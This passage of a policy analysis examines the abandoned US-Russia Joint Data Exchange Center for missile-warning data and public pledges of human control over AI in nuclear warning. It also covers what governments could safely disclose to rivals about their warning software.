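| Time of launch | Hours and minutes | When a sensor first detected the missile |
| Place of launch | Latitude and longitude to one minute of arc, or less than two kilometres | Which sensor detected it |
| Type | One of seven broad classes, such as "intercontinental" or "space launch vehicle" | The model, and the signal that identified it |
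| Direction | Whole degrees | The measured track |
| Area of impact | A format for the two sides to agree later | The margin of error |
| Time of impact, if known | Hours and minutes | The margin of error |
| Number | "Single" or "multiple" | How many missiles, and their separate targets |

For space rockets, the core data were only the time, place, type and direction. The memorandum called for "processed" information in near real time "if possible". At the White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Early Warning System Agreement*, held on the day of the signing, an official said the delay would be a minute or less. Officers from the two countries would have sat side by side, each with a map display of their own country's data, but with no display merging the two.

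The memorandum also ruled out naming the source of any data. A Russian officer would not have known whether an American report came from a satellite, a radar or both, and so whether two kinds of sensor had confirmed it. He also would not have learned how strong the signal was, what threshold it passed or how sure the Americans were. Steinbruner points out that without the statistical uncertainties, it would have been very difficult to compare the reports with Russia's own measurements.

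He also thought the figures were too coarse to work out where and when warheads would land, and simple arithmetic supports this. At a range of 10,000 kilometres, a one-degree difference in direction moves the landing point by about 110 kilometres. An intercontinental missile covers about 400 kilometres in a minute once its engines have stopped. A commander would also need to know how many missiles were coming, and the word "multiple" could mean two or 500.

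Even with the filter, exchanging detections would have revealed some of the launches each side missed. Each side already announced its long-range tests under the 1988 agreement, so each would have known when the other should be reporting a launch. If Russia had repeatedly failed to report American submarine tests in one part of the Pacific, American officers would have suspected a blind spot there. Russian officers could not easily have hidden the gap by copying the American notice, because the notice does not give the minute of launch. Steinbruner thought that Russia worried less than the United States about exposing its system, because the Russian system's limits were already well known.

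Another weakness was the need to decide which launches by other countries to report. Journalists at the briefing asked whether the center would have prevented the Norwegian rocket scare of 1995. The official said it would, because each side would report launches that the other might misinterpret, which would generally include rockets launched close to Russia. One journalist objected that the West had seen nothing ambiguous about the Norwegian rocket. To choose well, American officers would have had to predict what would confuse the Russian system, which requires some knowledge of how that system interprets its data. There would have been no duty to report an Israeli missile flying away from Russia.

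### Why the same filter works between allies

According to Steinbruner, Russia would have received essentially the same information that the United States had long passed to its allies and to its own regional commands outside the main nuclear operations. The official at the briefing also said the data would be similar in quality to what others received, but declined to name those others, even when a journalist suggested Britain.

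Allies can accept a filtered report more easily than rivals can because they rarely have reason to suspect the sender. If the United States tells an ally that a third country has launched a missile towards it, both governments want the report to be right. The ally does not need to know which satellite detected the launch, so the United States can keep its methods secret. When it wants closer cooperation, the United States can involve an ally directly, as it does with Canada, whose officers share in NORAD's work.

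The most important reports for Russia would have been about American missiles, because it would have wanted to know above all whether the United States had attacked it. Those reports would have come from the United States itself. Steinbruner writes that knowledgeable Russians preferred to begin with detailed data about a country that worried both sides, such as Iran, and to bring in other governments early.

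Washington had a reason to resist sharing precise data on Iranian launches. Its sensors work in much the same way wherever a missile takes off, so the data would also have shown Russia how well the United States could track a Russian launch. Russia later offered, in 2007 and 2008, to share data on Iranian missile tests from its radars at Armavir and at Gabala in Azerbaijan (Collina 2010, *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification*). An American official said in 2010 that Washington was still interested.

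### Why the center never opened

The governments had hoped to start in the autumn of 2001, but Steinbruner writes that by June the building stood abandoned on an overgrown lot in Moscow.

Officials mostly blamed taxes and liability for the delay. The memorandum had left both issues for later, and one article barred construction beyond design work until liability agreements were in force. According to a 2001 Fox News story, Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction. American officials feared setting a precedent that would cause trouble elsewhere. Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, told a seminar that the center could open for testing at the end of 2002 if diplomats settled these matters within two months.

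Seven years later, Jamison was still negotiating in Moscow. The State Department's leaked cable *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008) records a day of talks on who would pay for accidents. The Russian side asked what damage the Americans had in mind. Their examples included a drunken visitor destroying computers and a collision in the car park.

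By the end of the day the Russian lawyers had provisionally accepted that the two governments would not sue each other and that American officials would have some protection. They would not extend that protection to American contractors, who they thought should buy insurance and answer to Russian law like anyone else. The head of their delegation said his ministry could not defend corporate immunity to the Russian parliament.

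Some evidence suggests that politics was the deeper cause. Russia had already broken off talks once, over Yugoslavia. The new Bush administration put the agreement under review in 2001, and Steinbruner describes it as keener on missile defence, less inclined to work with Moscow and suspicious of anything Clinton had done. From 2006 the governments also had a model for the legal text, because they had settled liability for a joint plutonium disposal programme, which was much more hazardous than running an office. Collina's account, however, puts the tax and liability disputes first and Russian objections to Bush's missile defence plans second.

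But that programme is also evidence for the legal explanation. The two governments agreed on it in 2000, and liability alone took until 2006 to settle. Their lawyers could evidently spend years on such questions even when the project mattered to both sides.

Most likely, the legal dispute stopped construction and weak political interest let the dispute last. A U.S. president who badly wanted the center could have accepted the Russian position on contractors, since the Americans expected Russian subcontractors to supply most of the workers. By June 2008 the two sides had few other disagreements about liability, though the tax text still needed review. Russia and Georgia went to war that August, and the center did not open.

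Presidents Obama and Medvedev took up the idea of sharing warning data again in 2009 and 2010. Collina explains that its purpose had shifted from supporting Russia's weak warning system to promoting cooperation on missile defence. That tied it to one of the most contentious subjects between the two countries. The memorandum's ten-year term ended on 4 June 2010, twenty days before the presidents' second statement, and it is unclear whether the governments extended it.

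The failure also held up a related agreement. In December 2000 the two foreign ministers signed a memorandum on launch notifications that went beyond the 1988 agreement. A joint statement published by International Information Programs, a US government service, lists notices before and after launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, as well as notices of satellites that a government forces out of orbit and space experiments that could disturb warning radars. But according to a Russian factsheet reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US-Russia MOU on Missile Launches* (2000), the system was to depend on the Moscow center. The State Department's cable describes tax and liability as obstacles to both agreements. The 1988 notices could continue because they used existing offices.

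None of these accounts attributes the center's failure to a fear of exposing sensors, which the filter had largely resolved before the presidents signed. But the filter may have hurt the center indirectly, because it left the reports too coarse to improve Russian warning and so gave both governments less reason to settle their remaining disputes.

### Would Russian officers have believed it?

Several analysts doubted that the center would have helped when it mattered most, even if it had opened. Podvig (2004), in *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, thought it would probably have helped Russia make sense of the Norwegian rocket in 1995, but he was not certain it would be useful in a serious crisis, when each side would have reasons to doubt the other's information. Forden made a similar argument at the 2001 seminar. A Cato Institute paper calls the center "inherently ineffective" because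 Russians might not believe American data.

How much a shared warning display can reassure a rival depends on how likely its owner would be to hide an attack. Suppose that Russian radars report incoming missiles during a crisis and that Russian leaders think there is a 50% chance of a real attack. The American display is blank, showing no launch. It would certainly be blank if there were no attack, but the Americans might also keep it blank during a real one, with probability d. By Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, the odds of an attack then fall from 1 to d.

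If the Russians think faking a blank display would be very hard (d = 0.1), their estimate drops from 50% to about 9%. If they think an attacker would almost certainly manage it (d = 0.9), their estimate drops only to about 47%. The data and the display are the same in both cases, and only the Russians' opinion of the sender differs.

Critics disagreed about how to solve this problem. Forden wanted Washington to help Russia repair its own warning system, because Russian officers would believe their own sensors. Podvig opposed that as well, arguing that a one-time repair would raise confidence in the system faster than it improved performance. He preferred to change Russian procedures so that decisions didn't depend on the warning.

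Steinbruner proposed that both sides share far more, exchanging radar signals and infrared data as the sensors produced them, along with the algorithms that turn the data into tracks. In the arithmetic above, this would lower d, because an attacker would find it harder to invent a consistent stream of raw signals than to leave a map blank. He accepted major drawbacks, including the loss of any American ability to launch a surprise attack on Russia, and thought the plan would make the United States safer.

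Podvig also objected that new links make a complicated warning system more complicated, and that designers cannot predict how its parts will interact in a crisis. This objection applies to richer data too. His example is one side detecting an attack that the other does not report. The center was supposed to resolve such conflicts, but it could also create them. A blank American display might mean that no missile had flown, that American sensors had missed it, or that Washington was lying. If software discards false tracks, a blank display might also mean that it had removed a real launch before anyone saw it.

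The Cato paper suggests that filtered data might be more credible when it comes from countries outside the conflict. In a crisis among China, India and Pakistan, it argues, Russia and the United States could supply information from their sensors through joint centers. The states in the crisis might still doubt such reports, especially if they thought that Moscow or Washington favored one of them.

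### A pair of satellites for two rivals

The Russian-American Observation Satellite project, or RAMOS, would have avoided the question of whose data to believe, because the two countries planned to develop and operate its two infrared satellites together. The satellites would have viewed a rising missile from different angles at the same moment, much as two eyes judge distance. Steinbruner explains that this would have allowed accurate estimates of where the warheads would land as soon as the engines stopped. It would also have produced three-dimensional images of the natural background, useful for weather forecasting as well as tracking.

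If two rivals built a satellite together, engineers from both countries would know its limits, neither government would need to filter its data for the other, and the existing national satellites could stay secret. But each side would also know that its rival knew the new satellite's blind spots, so both would still want their own sensors as a backup. By 2001 neither government had connected the joint satellite project to the center in Moscow. The United States later cancelled the project, and neither of its two satellites flew.

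### The closest precedent for AI

The table sets out what each arrangement would look like if two states applied it to AI in attack assessment.

| Precedent | Equivalent for AI in attack assessment | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Announcing locks on weapons | Announcing that no alert goes further until an officer confirms it | A lock stops a weapon whatever people believe, but an officer may approve anything the software shows |
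| 1971 accident agreement | Reporting a software error that caused a serious alarm | The owner must notice the error and choose to report it |
| 1988 launch notices | Giving notice of a major software change | A rival can detect a missile test but not an update |
| Joint Data Exchange Center | Comparing what each side's software reports about the same event | The results come without reasons, and a rival may doubt them in a crisis |
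| RAMOS | Building a test system together | It shows nothing about the software that each side really uses |

The Joint Data Exchange Center is the closest precedent because it was the only arrangement meant to deal with a disagreement between two warning systems while it was happening. It would not have required either side to open its software. If an American model had reported a launch from Siberia that never took place, Russian officers at the center would have known that their forces had fired nothing, and could have said so within minutes to the Americans they worked beside every day. The memorandum made resolving such ambiguous situations one of the center's tasks, but left a joint commission to write the procedures.

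Machine learning undermines the comparison in ways that the negotiators of 2000 did not have to consider. Routine launches are mostly single tests and space rockets. Even if two systems agreed on all of them for years, their owners would not know how a learned model would behave if many missiles appeared at once or if someone fed it false data. Agreement would also be weaker evidence if the two sides had trained their models on similar examples, since both might misread the same unusual signal. The officers could compare only the results that their systems did not filter out, and they could not tell whether an analyst had checked an American report or had simply passed on a high-confidence score.

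The announcement about the locks is a better guide on that last point because it concerned a safeguard in the chain of command. A government could similarly announce that an officer must confirm every alert. But a lock is a separate device with one simple job, so a rival can learn most of what matters from a short description. The value of an officer's confirmation depends on what the officer sees, how long they have and how often they disagree with the software, and some of those details would help an attacker.

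Of these ideas, only Steinbruner's proposal to exchange algorithms would have shared the process of judgment itself. He thought the exchange was much more likely to improve both sides' methods than to endanger either side. That was reasonable in 2001 for rules that engineers had written and could rewrite if a rival found a flaw. It is much harder to defend for a learned model, because retraining might not remove the flaw.

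## How much do public pledges of human control tell a rival?

Some governments have publicly promised to keep people in charge of their nuclear weapons. These promises are declaratory disclosures, meaning public statements of policy or limits that reveal nothing about how a system works. An attacker learns almost nothing from them, so they largely avoid the transparency–security tradeoff. But a rival may also learn almost nothing from them, because a promise may not cover the step that worries the rival, or the government may not mean it.

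The exact words of a pledge matter because "human control" has no agreed scope. Everyone who uses the term means that people decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but governments differ over whether it also covers the assessments that inform that decision.

### What governments have promised

The Biden administration made the broadest American promise in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022. It committed the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to work done before any order, which could include checking a satellite report, assessing an attack and preparing the President's options.

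France, Britain and the United States had used similar words a few months earlier, in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) quotes the French and British promise to keep people in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy uses the narrower phrase "human political control", which suggests ministers' authority more than officers' checks.

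In February 2023 Washington proposed a declaration on military AI that asked every state to accept the wider version, the "informing and executing" sentence, but it removed the sentence from the final text, published that November.

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the Western commitment. Six months later, on 16 November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a real change in what China was willing to say jointly with the United States, but the promise covers only the decision. Either country could keep the promise while letting software detect, classify and assess an attack with no human check before showing the result to its leader.

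India's promise has the same limit. Its delegate told a UN committee on 19 October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). Russia has made no comparable commitment.

### What came out of the 2026 summits

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Neither step determines who checks a nuclear warning, but the new name could affect later promises. Read literally, a pledge about "super intelligence" would not cover the Space Force's false-track software, which only weighs a few dozen features of each track.

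Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that did not mention AI or human control. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no date for it (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The declaration's other three points covered United Nations reform, fuel supplies and international courts. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

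Trump and Xi also met separately that day. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's own view and does not record that Trump agreed. Trump said only that they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

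US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went much further in a CNBC interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying that the two presidents had agreed that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He also said both sides accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

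If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement is broader than the one in Lima because it also covers conventional war. But being "involved" in an operation is weaker than controlling it. Bessent's account also has much less standing. Both governments published the Lima sentence, and the General Assembly later recorded it as a joint affirmation. Bessent was speaking in an interview, and a Chinese official could deny his account without contradicting anything Beijing had published.

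| Statement | Covers the decision to use nuclear weapons? | Covers warning and attack assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Yes | Probably, for any step that counts as "critical to informing" the President |
| France and Britain, 2022 | Yes | Probably, on the same condition |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Yes | No |
| India, October 2026 | Yes | No |
| Trump, Xi and Putin, Shenzhen declaration | No | No |
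| Xi's call, as reported by China | By implication | By implication, since he set no limit |
| Bessent's account of Trump and Xi | Yes, as a "major military operation" | Unclear, since a warning is not an operation |

### Testing the words on past cases

The Soviet Perimeter system shows how much these differences could matter. It left the last step to a bunker crew, so a Soviet government could have argued that the system met the Lima standard. The Western wording would have been harder to satisfy, because no person checked the sensors' finding that an attack had taken place.

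The Soviet risk-estimating program VRYAN would also have passed the Lima test, because it made no decisions. Its harm came from the biased information it gave officials.

In 1983 Stanislav Petrov judged a computer's report of a missile attack false before it reached anyone who could order a launch. A pledge of human control over "informing" launch decisions seems to require someone in his role, but a pledge that covers only the launch decision itself does not.

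But even the Western wording would not have prevented the false alarm of November 1979. People were involved at every stage, but the data they saw were false. A person in the loop reduces the danger only if that person has an independent way to check the data.

The owner of a system also has wide latitude in interpreting the word "critical." Suppose that software deletes a track as false before an operator sees it. If the track was a real missile, the deletion affected what the President knew. But a government could reply that the critical action is the NORAD commander's validation of whatever reaches him, and that a person still performs it. The two public descriptions of the Space Force's software differ on whether it deletes tracks before an operator sees them. American officials could describe either design as consistent with the 2022 review, so a Russian officer who read the review would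 not know which one the Space Force had built.

### The General Assembly's attempt

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which demanded "human control and oversight" of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI. The demand is broader than any of the national pledges because it covers the systems as a whole, not only decisions or critical actions.

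The resolution never mentions early warning. Its demand would still cover early warning under American doctrine, because STRATCOM's instruction treats warning as an NC3 function. But a state that runs its warning satellites under a separate command could argue that they are outside the resolution. The drafters seem to have had early warning in mind, since they worried elsewhere in the text about AI shortening the time to respond and producing "flawed, inaccurate or misleading outputs".

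The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish national policies that put human control into practice, and to tell relevant forums about the mechanisms. It said they should do so voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". That phrase lets each government decide for itself what is too dangerous to reveal.

The vote was 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations record, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among those against, and China abstained. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, found it unsurprising that no nuclear weapon state voted in favour, given how these states resist rules on their use of nuclear weapons.

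The American delegation stated its objection most clearly when discussing a companion resolution on military AI in general. It warned that the resolution could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States then voted against the nuclear resolution as well.

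Britain and France must have had a different reason. The companion resolution passed by 167 votes to five, with five abstentions, and neither country opposed it or abstained. They opposed only the nuclear text, although its preamble quotes their own pledge. Two parts of its wording are likely explanations. It demands control over whole command systems, which could include routine automation that British and French officers do not consider critical. It also opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, a position that nuclear-armed states seldom endorse without qualification. Their votes are therefore poor evidence that either country plans to remove people from its nuclear decisions.

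*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, calls the resolution a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026, but other forums made little progress that year. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026), so its members agreed on no common language about AI.

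In December 2026, 75 states at a conference on the treaty that bans nuclear weapons urged nuclear-armed states to keep their arsenals fully under human control, and warned about AI in nuclear command. All nine nuclear-armed states did not attend, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), a report in Telugu. Most of the pressure for a wider promise comes from states without nuclear weapons, which therefore have nothing to disclose.

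### When a pledge changes a rival's mind

A pledge is informative if a state that means it is much more likely to make it than a state that does not. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a state is sincere, meaning that it keeps people in control of the step the pledge covers. Out of 200 such states, the rival would expect 100 to be sincere.

Suppose a rival is judging a group of states, half of which are sincere about keeping humans in control. If making the pledge is easy, most of them will do it. Say 90 sincere states and 70 insincere ones pledge. Since 90 of the 160 pledges are sincere, the rival's confidence that a pledging state is sincere rises from 50% to only 56%. Now suppose the states could do something more burdensome, such as passing a law that they would find hard to evade. The burden deters some sincere states, so 60 of them do it, but only 10 insincere ones do.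 Since 60 of these 70 states are sincere, the rival's confidence in them rises to 86%.

The result also depends on what the rival believed beforehand:

| Belief that the state is sincere, before | After the cheap pledge | After the costlier act |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | 40% |
| 50% | 56% | 86% |
| 90% | 92% | 98% |

A public promise that people will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons may tell a rival little, even if it is true. Leaders dislike giving up control, and few governments seem to want a machine to start a nuclear war, so most rivals probably believed that people would decide before anyone promised it. Rivals know much less about how people check warning software, so a believable promise about that could change their minds more.

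Repeating a pledge that is easy to make insincerely adds very little evidence. If each repetition were new evidence, five of them would raise a rival's belief in the pledge from 50% to about 78%. But a government willing to make an insincere promise once will usually make it again. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, traces the Shenzhen sentence about nuclear war back to Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985. The leaders of the five permanent members of the Security Council repeated it on 3 January 2022, and 52 days later Russia invaded Ukraine and began to hint at using nuclear weapons. The invasion did not strictly break the promise, since no nuclear war followed, but the sentence had given other governments no warning of how Russia would behave.

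A rival can learn more from a state's refusal to make an easy pledge than from the pledge itself. In the example, ten sincere states and 30 insincere ones stay silent, so the rival's estimate of the chance that a silent state is sincere falls from 50% to 25%. By this reasoning, Russia's silence should worry its rivals more than China's statement reassures them. But a sincere state may stay silent because it dislikes a standard that Washington wrote, or because it wants the bargaining power that Schwartz and Horowitz found in automated threats. If 30 sincere states stayed silent instead of ten, the rival would learn nothing from silence.

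### What makes a statement costly

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguishes between signals that burden a government when it sends them and signals that harm it only if it later breaks its word. Making a pledge about software is almost no burden, so the pledge's credibility mostly depends on how much breaking it would harm the government. Domestic law, military doctrine, legislative oversight and public testimony can each increase that harm.

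Officials who break a law are exposed to courts, auditors and political opponents. The US defence authorisation act for 2025 includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. The principle covers carrying out the decision but not the warnings that inform the President, and the statement sets no penalty. In 2023 four members of Congress proposed a stronger bill that would have banned spending on any autonomous weapon that could launch a nuclear weapon without "meaningful human control". A spending ban is harder to evade because spending leaves records, but Congress did not pass the bill.

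Doctrine gives a rival some evidence of how a government operates because officers train by it. If the written rules require a person to confirm each alert and the real system does not, hundreds of people will notice, and one of them may talk. But a government can usually rewrite its doctrine without asking anyone, and a later president could drop the promise in the 2022 review.

Legislative oversight gives a rival indirect evidence about whether a pledge is being kept. A congressional committee can read classified test results that Moscow will never see. Its members may have political reasons to expose a failure, so their silence is some evidence that they have found none. That evidence is weak if a rival thinks American legislators of both parties would hide a weakness from it.

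Public testimony makes a named person responsible for a promise. If General Cotton's assurance to Congress about human judgment had been false, he would have risked his career and possibly prosecution, because knowingly misleading Congress can be a crime. Legislators can also ask a witness questions that a written pledge leaves unanswered, such as whether software may delete a track before an operator sees it.

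All four depend on institutions that can embarrass or punish the government. Suppose legislatures did as the leadership wished, and 50 of the 100 insincere states would pass the law along with the 60 sincere ones. Passing it would then raise the rival's belief that a state is sincere only from 50% to 55%. The same law is therefore much weaker evidence from Beijing or Moscow than from Washington. Autocratic governments may need other ways to make a promise awkward to break, such as publicly ordering their forces to follow it.

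A public promise can also create a legal duty to other states. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Other countries could detect such a test, so France could not have secretly broken its promise. The Soviet Union's 1982 promise never to use nuclear weapons first required no change that outsiders could observe. Most Western governments did not believe it, and Russia dropped it in 1993. A promise about warning software is closer to the Soviet case, because outsiders cannot see changes to the software.

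### Extending the promises to warning and decision support

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments need to turn the broad political principle of human control into operational safeguards through cooperative agreements. Resolution 80/23 similarly calls for states to put their policies into practice. The simplest first step would be for each government to extend its public promise of human control to cover the assessments behind a launch decision as well as the decision itself.

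For a pledge of human control to tell a rival much, governments would first have to publish what they mean by its terms. A state might truthfully announce that it has no AI in its warning system and still run fixed-rule software that passes alerts on without any human check. Governments would have to say whether "AI" includes such software, and whether "super intelligence" includes a small program that sorts tracks. They would also have to define "decision". If deleting a false track counts as one, then a promise that people make all the decisions means that operators must review every false track, and the Space Force's software could not delete any on its own.

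Some analysts want rivals to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control". The definition would have to say what makes a person's approval more than a formality, such as having time to consider the evidence, access to data that did not come through the model, and the ability to refuse without permission. Under such a definition, Petrov would have had meaningful control, but an officer with two seconds to accept a merged verdict would not.

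A shared definition of human control would make it harder for two governments to sign the same sentence and mean different things by it. It would also be slow to negotiate, because each side would try to make it fit its own procedures. China probably lacks a firm rule that two kinds of sensor must agree, so it might resist a definition that required one. A definition precise enough to be useful, such as a minimum review time in minutes, would also reveal to an attacker how long the other side's review takes.

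The table gives some sentences that a government could publish, and what others would learn if they believed them.

| Possible public statement | What a rival would learn | What an attacker would learn |
|---|---|---|
| No warning system can send a launch order by itself | A software error cannot fire a missile without someone acting on it | Almost nothing |
| A trained officer reviews every attack assessment before it reaches the leader | A false result has to get past a person | That the process includes at least one human step, which it would probably assume |
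| Operators can see every track that software marks as false | People can catch a real missile that the software rejects | Very little |
| Two kinds of sensor must agree, and a merged result counts as only one | One faulty model cannot confirm its own mistake | That disabling one kind of sensor might delay a response |

The first three statements describe how people supervise the software and reveal almost nothing about coverage, thresholds or models. The fourth would reassure a rival more than the others, but it would also help an attacker. A government could soften it by saying that it normally seeks two kinds of confirmation but keeps the right to act on one. That would be less useful to an attacker, but it would also leave the rival less sure that one bad sensor cannot start a war.

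Public pledges of human control would not show whether officers have become so used to agreeing with the software that they no longer question it. A government could publish how often its officers overrule the software, but an attacker could use that figure.

### Do vague promises do any good?

The obvious complaint about pledges of human control is that they are too vague to reassure anyone. Croucher wrote that what the three leaders agreed in Shenzhen would fit on an index card that probably belonged in the trash. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, quoted by The Korea Times, called the sentence on nuclear war positive but said "we need much more than rhetoric". Military planners have even less reason to be reassured, because they prepare for what a rival can do and cannot rely on its promises.

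Vague pledges could also do harm, because a government that has promised human control might consider the subject settled and refuse to discuss its warning software. The Lima sentence carries some of this risk because it lets both governments claim a success on AI and nuclear weapons while leaving out the part of the chain where governments are most likely to use AI.

Defenders reply that even a vague promise gives others a standard to judge the government by. The UN resolution, for example, quoted the American, Chinese, French and British promises and urged other states to make similar ones. A government also has to explain conduct that seems to conflict with its promise, at least where journalists and legislators can ask. Officials can use the promise too, such as when they object to a contractor's design that leaves out the human check.

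How well this works depends on the pledge's wording. The Defense Innovation Unit's request for fusion software allows alerts to pass through "automated workflows". If the Pentagon ever connected that software to the system that warns the President, a critic could cite the 2022 review and ask whether a person was still in the loop for an action critical to informing him. The critic could not use the Lima sentence this way, because the President would still be making the decision.

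The other condition is that somebody can discover a violation. The critic in this example would start from a public procurement document, and the United States publishes many. Outsiders have no Russian or Chinese equivalent, so critics would have much less evidence for checking an identical promise from Moscow or Beijing. Americans might then reasonably ask why their government should accept a standard that only it can be caught breaking. But the United States would lose little by promising what it intended to do anyway, and American officers would be safer with a person in the chain whether or not anyone in Moscow believed the promise.

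## What could governments disclose to each other in private?

Officials keep public pledges general because anyone can read them. They can say more in private, where they choose who hears it. Limited disclosure means giving selected facts to chosen governments under agreed confidentiality rules. For example, Washington could tell Beijing how its officers respond to a software failure without also telling North Korea. Officials could also answer follow-up questions and admit faults that would embarrass them at home.

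The government that receives a confidential disclosure can still use it against the state that made it, and the governments that most need reassurance are also the most likely attackers. A state therefore has to choose what to disclose in private almost as carefully as what to publish.

### What each layer could offer

The table takes examples from the six layers of a warning and decision-support architecture.

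| Layer | Example of a private disclosure | What a rival would learn | What it would expose | Could the rival check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Functions from which the state excludes AI, such as composing launch orders | Which steps a faulty model cannot affect | Where AI is in use, if the list is long enough to work out the rest | Barely |
| Human checkpoints | How many people must confirm an alert before it reaches the leader | How many people an error has to get past | A rough minimum time for the assessment | Partly, from exercises and former officers |
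| Human checkpoints | The fallback when software fails | Whether a computer failure would put forces on higher alert | What an attacker would gain by making the software fail | Partly, if the state demonstrates it |
| Testing and oversight | What kind of body reviews failures, and whether it can order the software switched off | Whether anyone independent investigates | Little, unless the state names the office | Partly, where legislators or auditors publish reports |
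| Performance | Notice that an AI error has caused a serious alarm | That unusual military activity was a mistake | That the system failed, and possibly why | Often, because the rival may have seen forces move |
| Sensors and thresholds | The rule for satellites and radars that disagree | Whether one bad sensor could start a war | Which sensor to disable or deceive | No |
| Models and data | Whether the model can change without a person's approval | Whether test results still apply to the software in use | Almost nothing | No |
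| Models and data | Types of false alarm in the training examples | Whether the software has learned from past mistakes | Types that are missing | No |

No experiment has compared these disclosures, so any ranking of them is a judgement. By the reasoning in the table, notice of AI-related alarms offers the most reassurance for the least exposure. When American bomber crews started their engines because of a faulty message in June 1980, a Soviet officer watching them would have had to guess why. A prompt notice would have explained what he saw, and an attacker could have done little with it because the event was already over.

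A long series of notices would reveal more. If most of the alarms fell around the September equinox, as the 1983 Soviet one did, a rival might suspect that sunlight was still causing false alarms in the satellites. Governments could reveal less by reporting only when an alert began, which forces changed their readiness, when they would return to normal, and a cause no more specific than "software". Reporting every false alarm would produce too many notices, since the Space Force had about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. A duty to report only those that move forces or reach the head of state would produce very few notices.

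A government could also disclose that a model in its warning system cannot change without approval. Some machine-learning systems keep learning after installation, so a test from last year may no longer describe how they behave. Knowing that a warning system cannot change this way would reassure a rival and give an attacker almost no advantage. It is similarly safe to disclose what type of body reviews failures. However, a rival would have little or no means of checking either disclosure.

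The rule for handling conflicting sensors is probably what a rival would most like to know, and it is among the most dangerous facts to share. But a government could disclose part of it, saying that software never settles a disagreement between satellites and radars and that a person always sees it. The rival would learn that one faulty model could not hide a conflict from the officers on duty, but not which sensor those officers tend to believe. This partial disclosure belongs near the top of the ranking, while the full rule belongs near the bottom with the training examples.

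The number of checkpoints and the fallback procedure fall between the details that are safe to share and those that are not, because they would reveal much more about a slow system than about a fast one.

### What American officials and engineers proposed

The study by Wehsener and colleagues for the US State Department, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, shows what people close to the subject might want from such exchanges. The researchers conducted interviews, panel discussions, workshops on both US coasts and a tabletop exercise. Participants included senior officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office, as well as AI safety researchers.

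In the exercise, players advised a leader during a crisis among four invented countries. The game added AI in stages, starting with an initial use in nuclear command systems, followed by data fusion, decision support and targeting. An adversary also attacked the decision-support tool. Players trusted the AI tools less than human sources, but the study gives no figure for the difference and recommends measuring it. Some players said that leaders learn how much to doubt a human source but lack that sense for an algorithm, while others thought that people overrate human intelligence. Some would have kept the tools running during the crisis to see how well they performed, without relying on them.

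A rival worried that American officers simply follow their computers' recommendations might find this reassuring, but it is weak evidence about real officers. The players used unfamiliar tools in a game, whereas an officer may have seen the same program be right for years. Participants also worried that decision-makers might make the opposite mistake and overestimate a machine's accuracy.

One technical expert in the exercise distinguished two uses of the same program. It can flag a possible attack for people to check, or people can use it to check a suspicion they already have. The second use is much more dangerous because the program's mistakes may go uncaught. A government could tell a rival which way it uses its software without describing how the software works.

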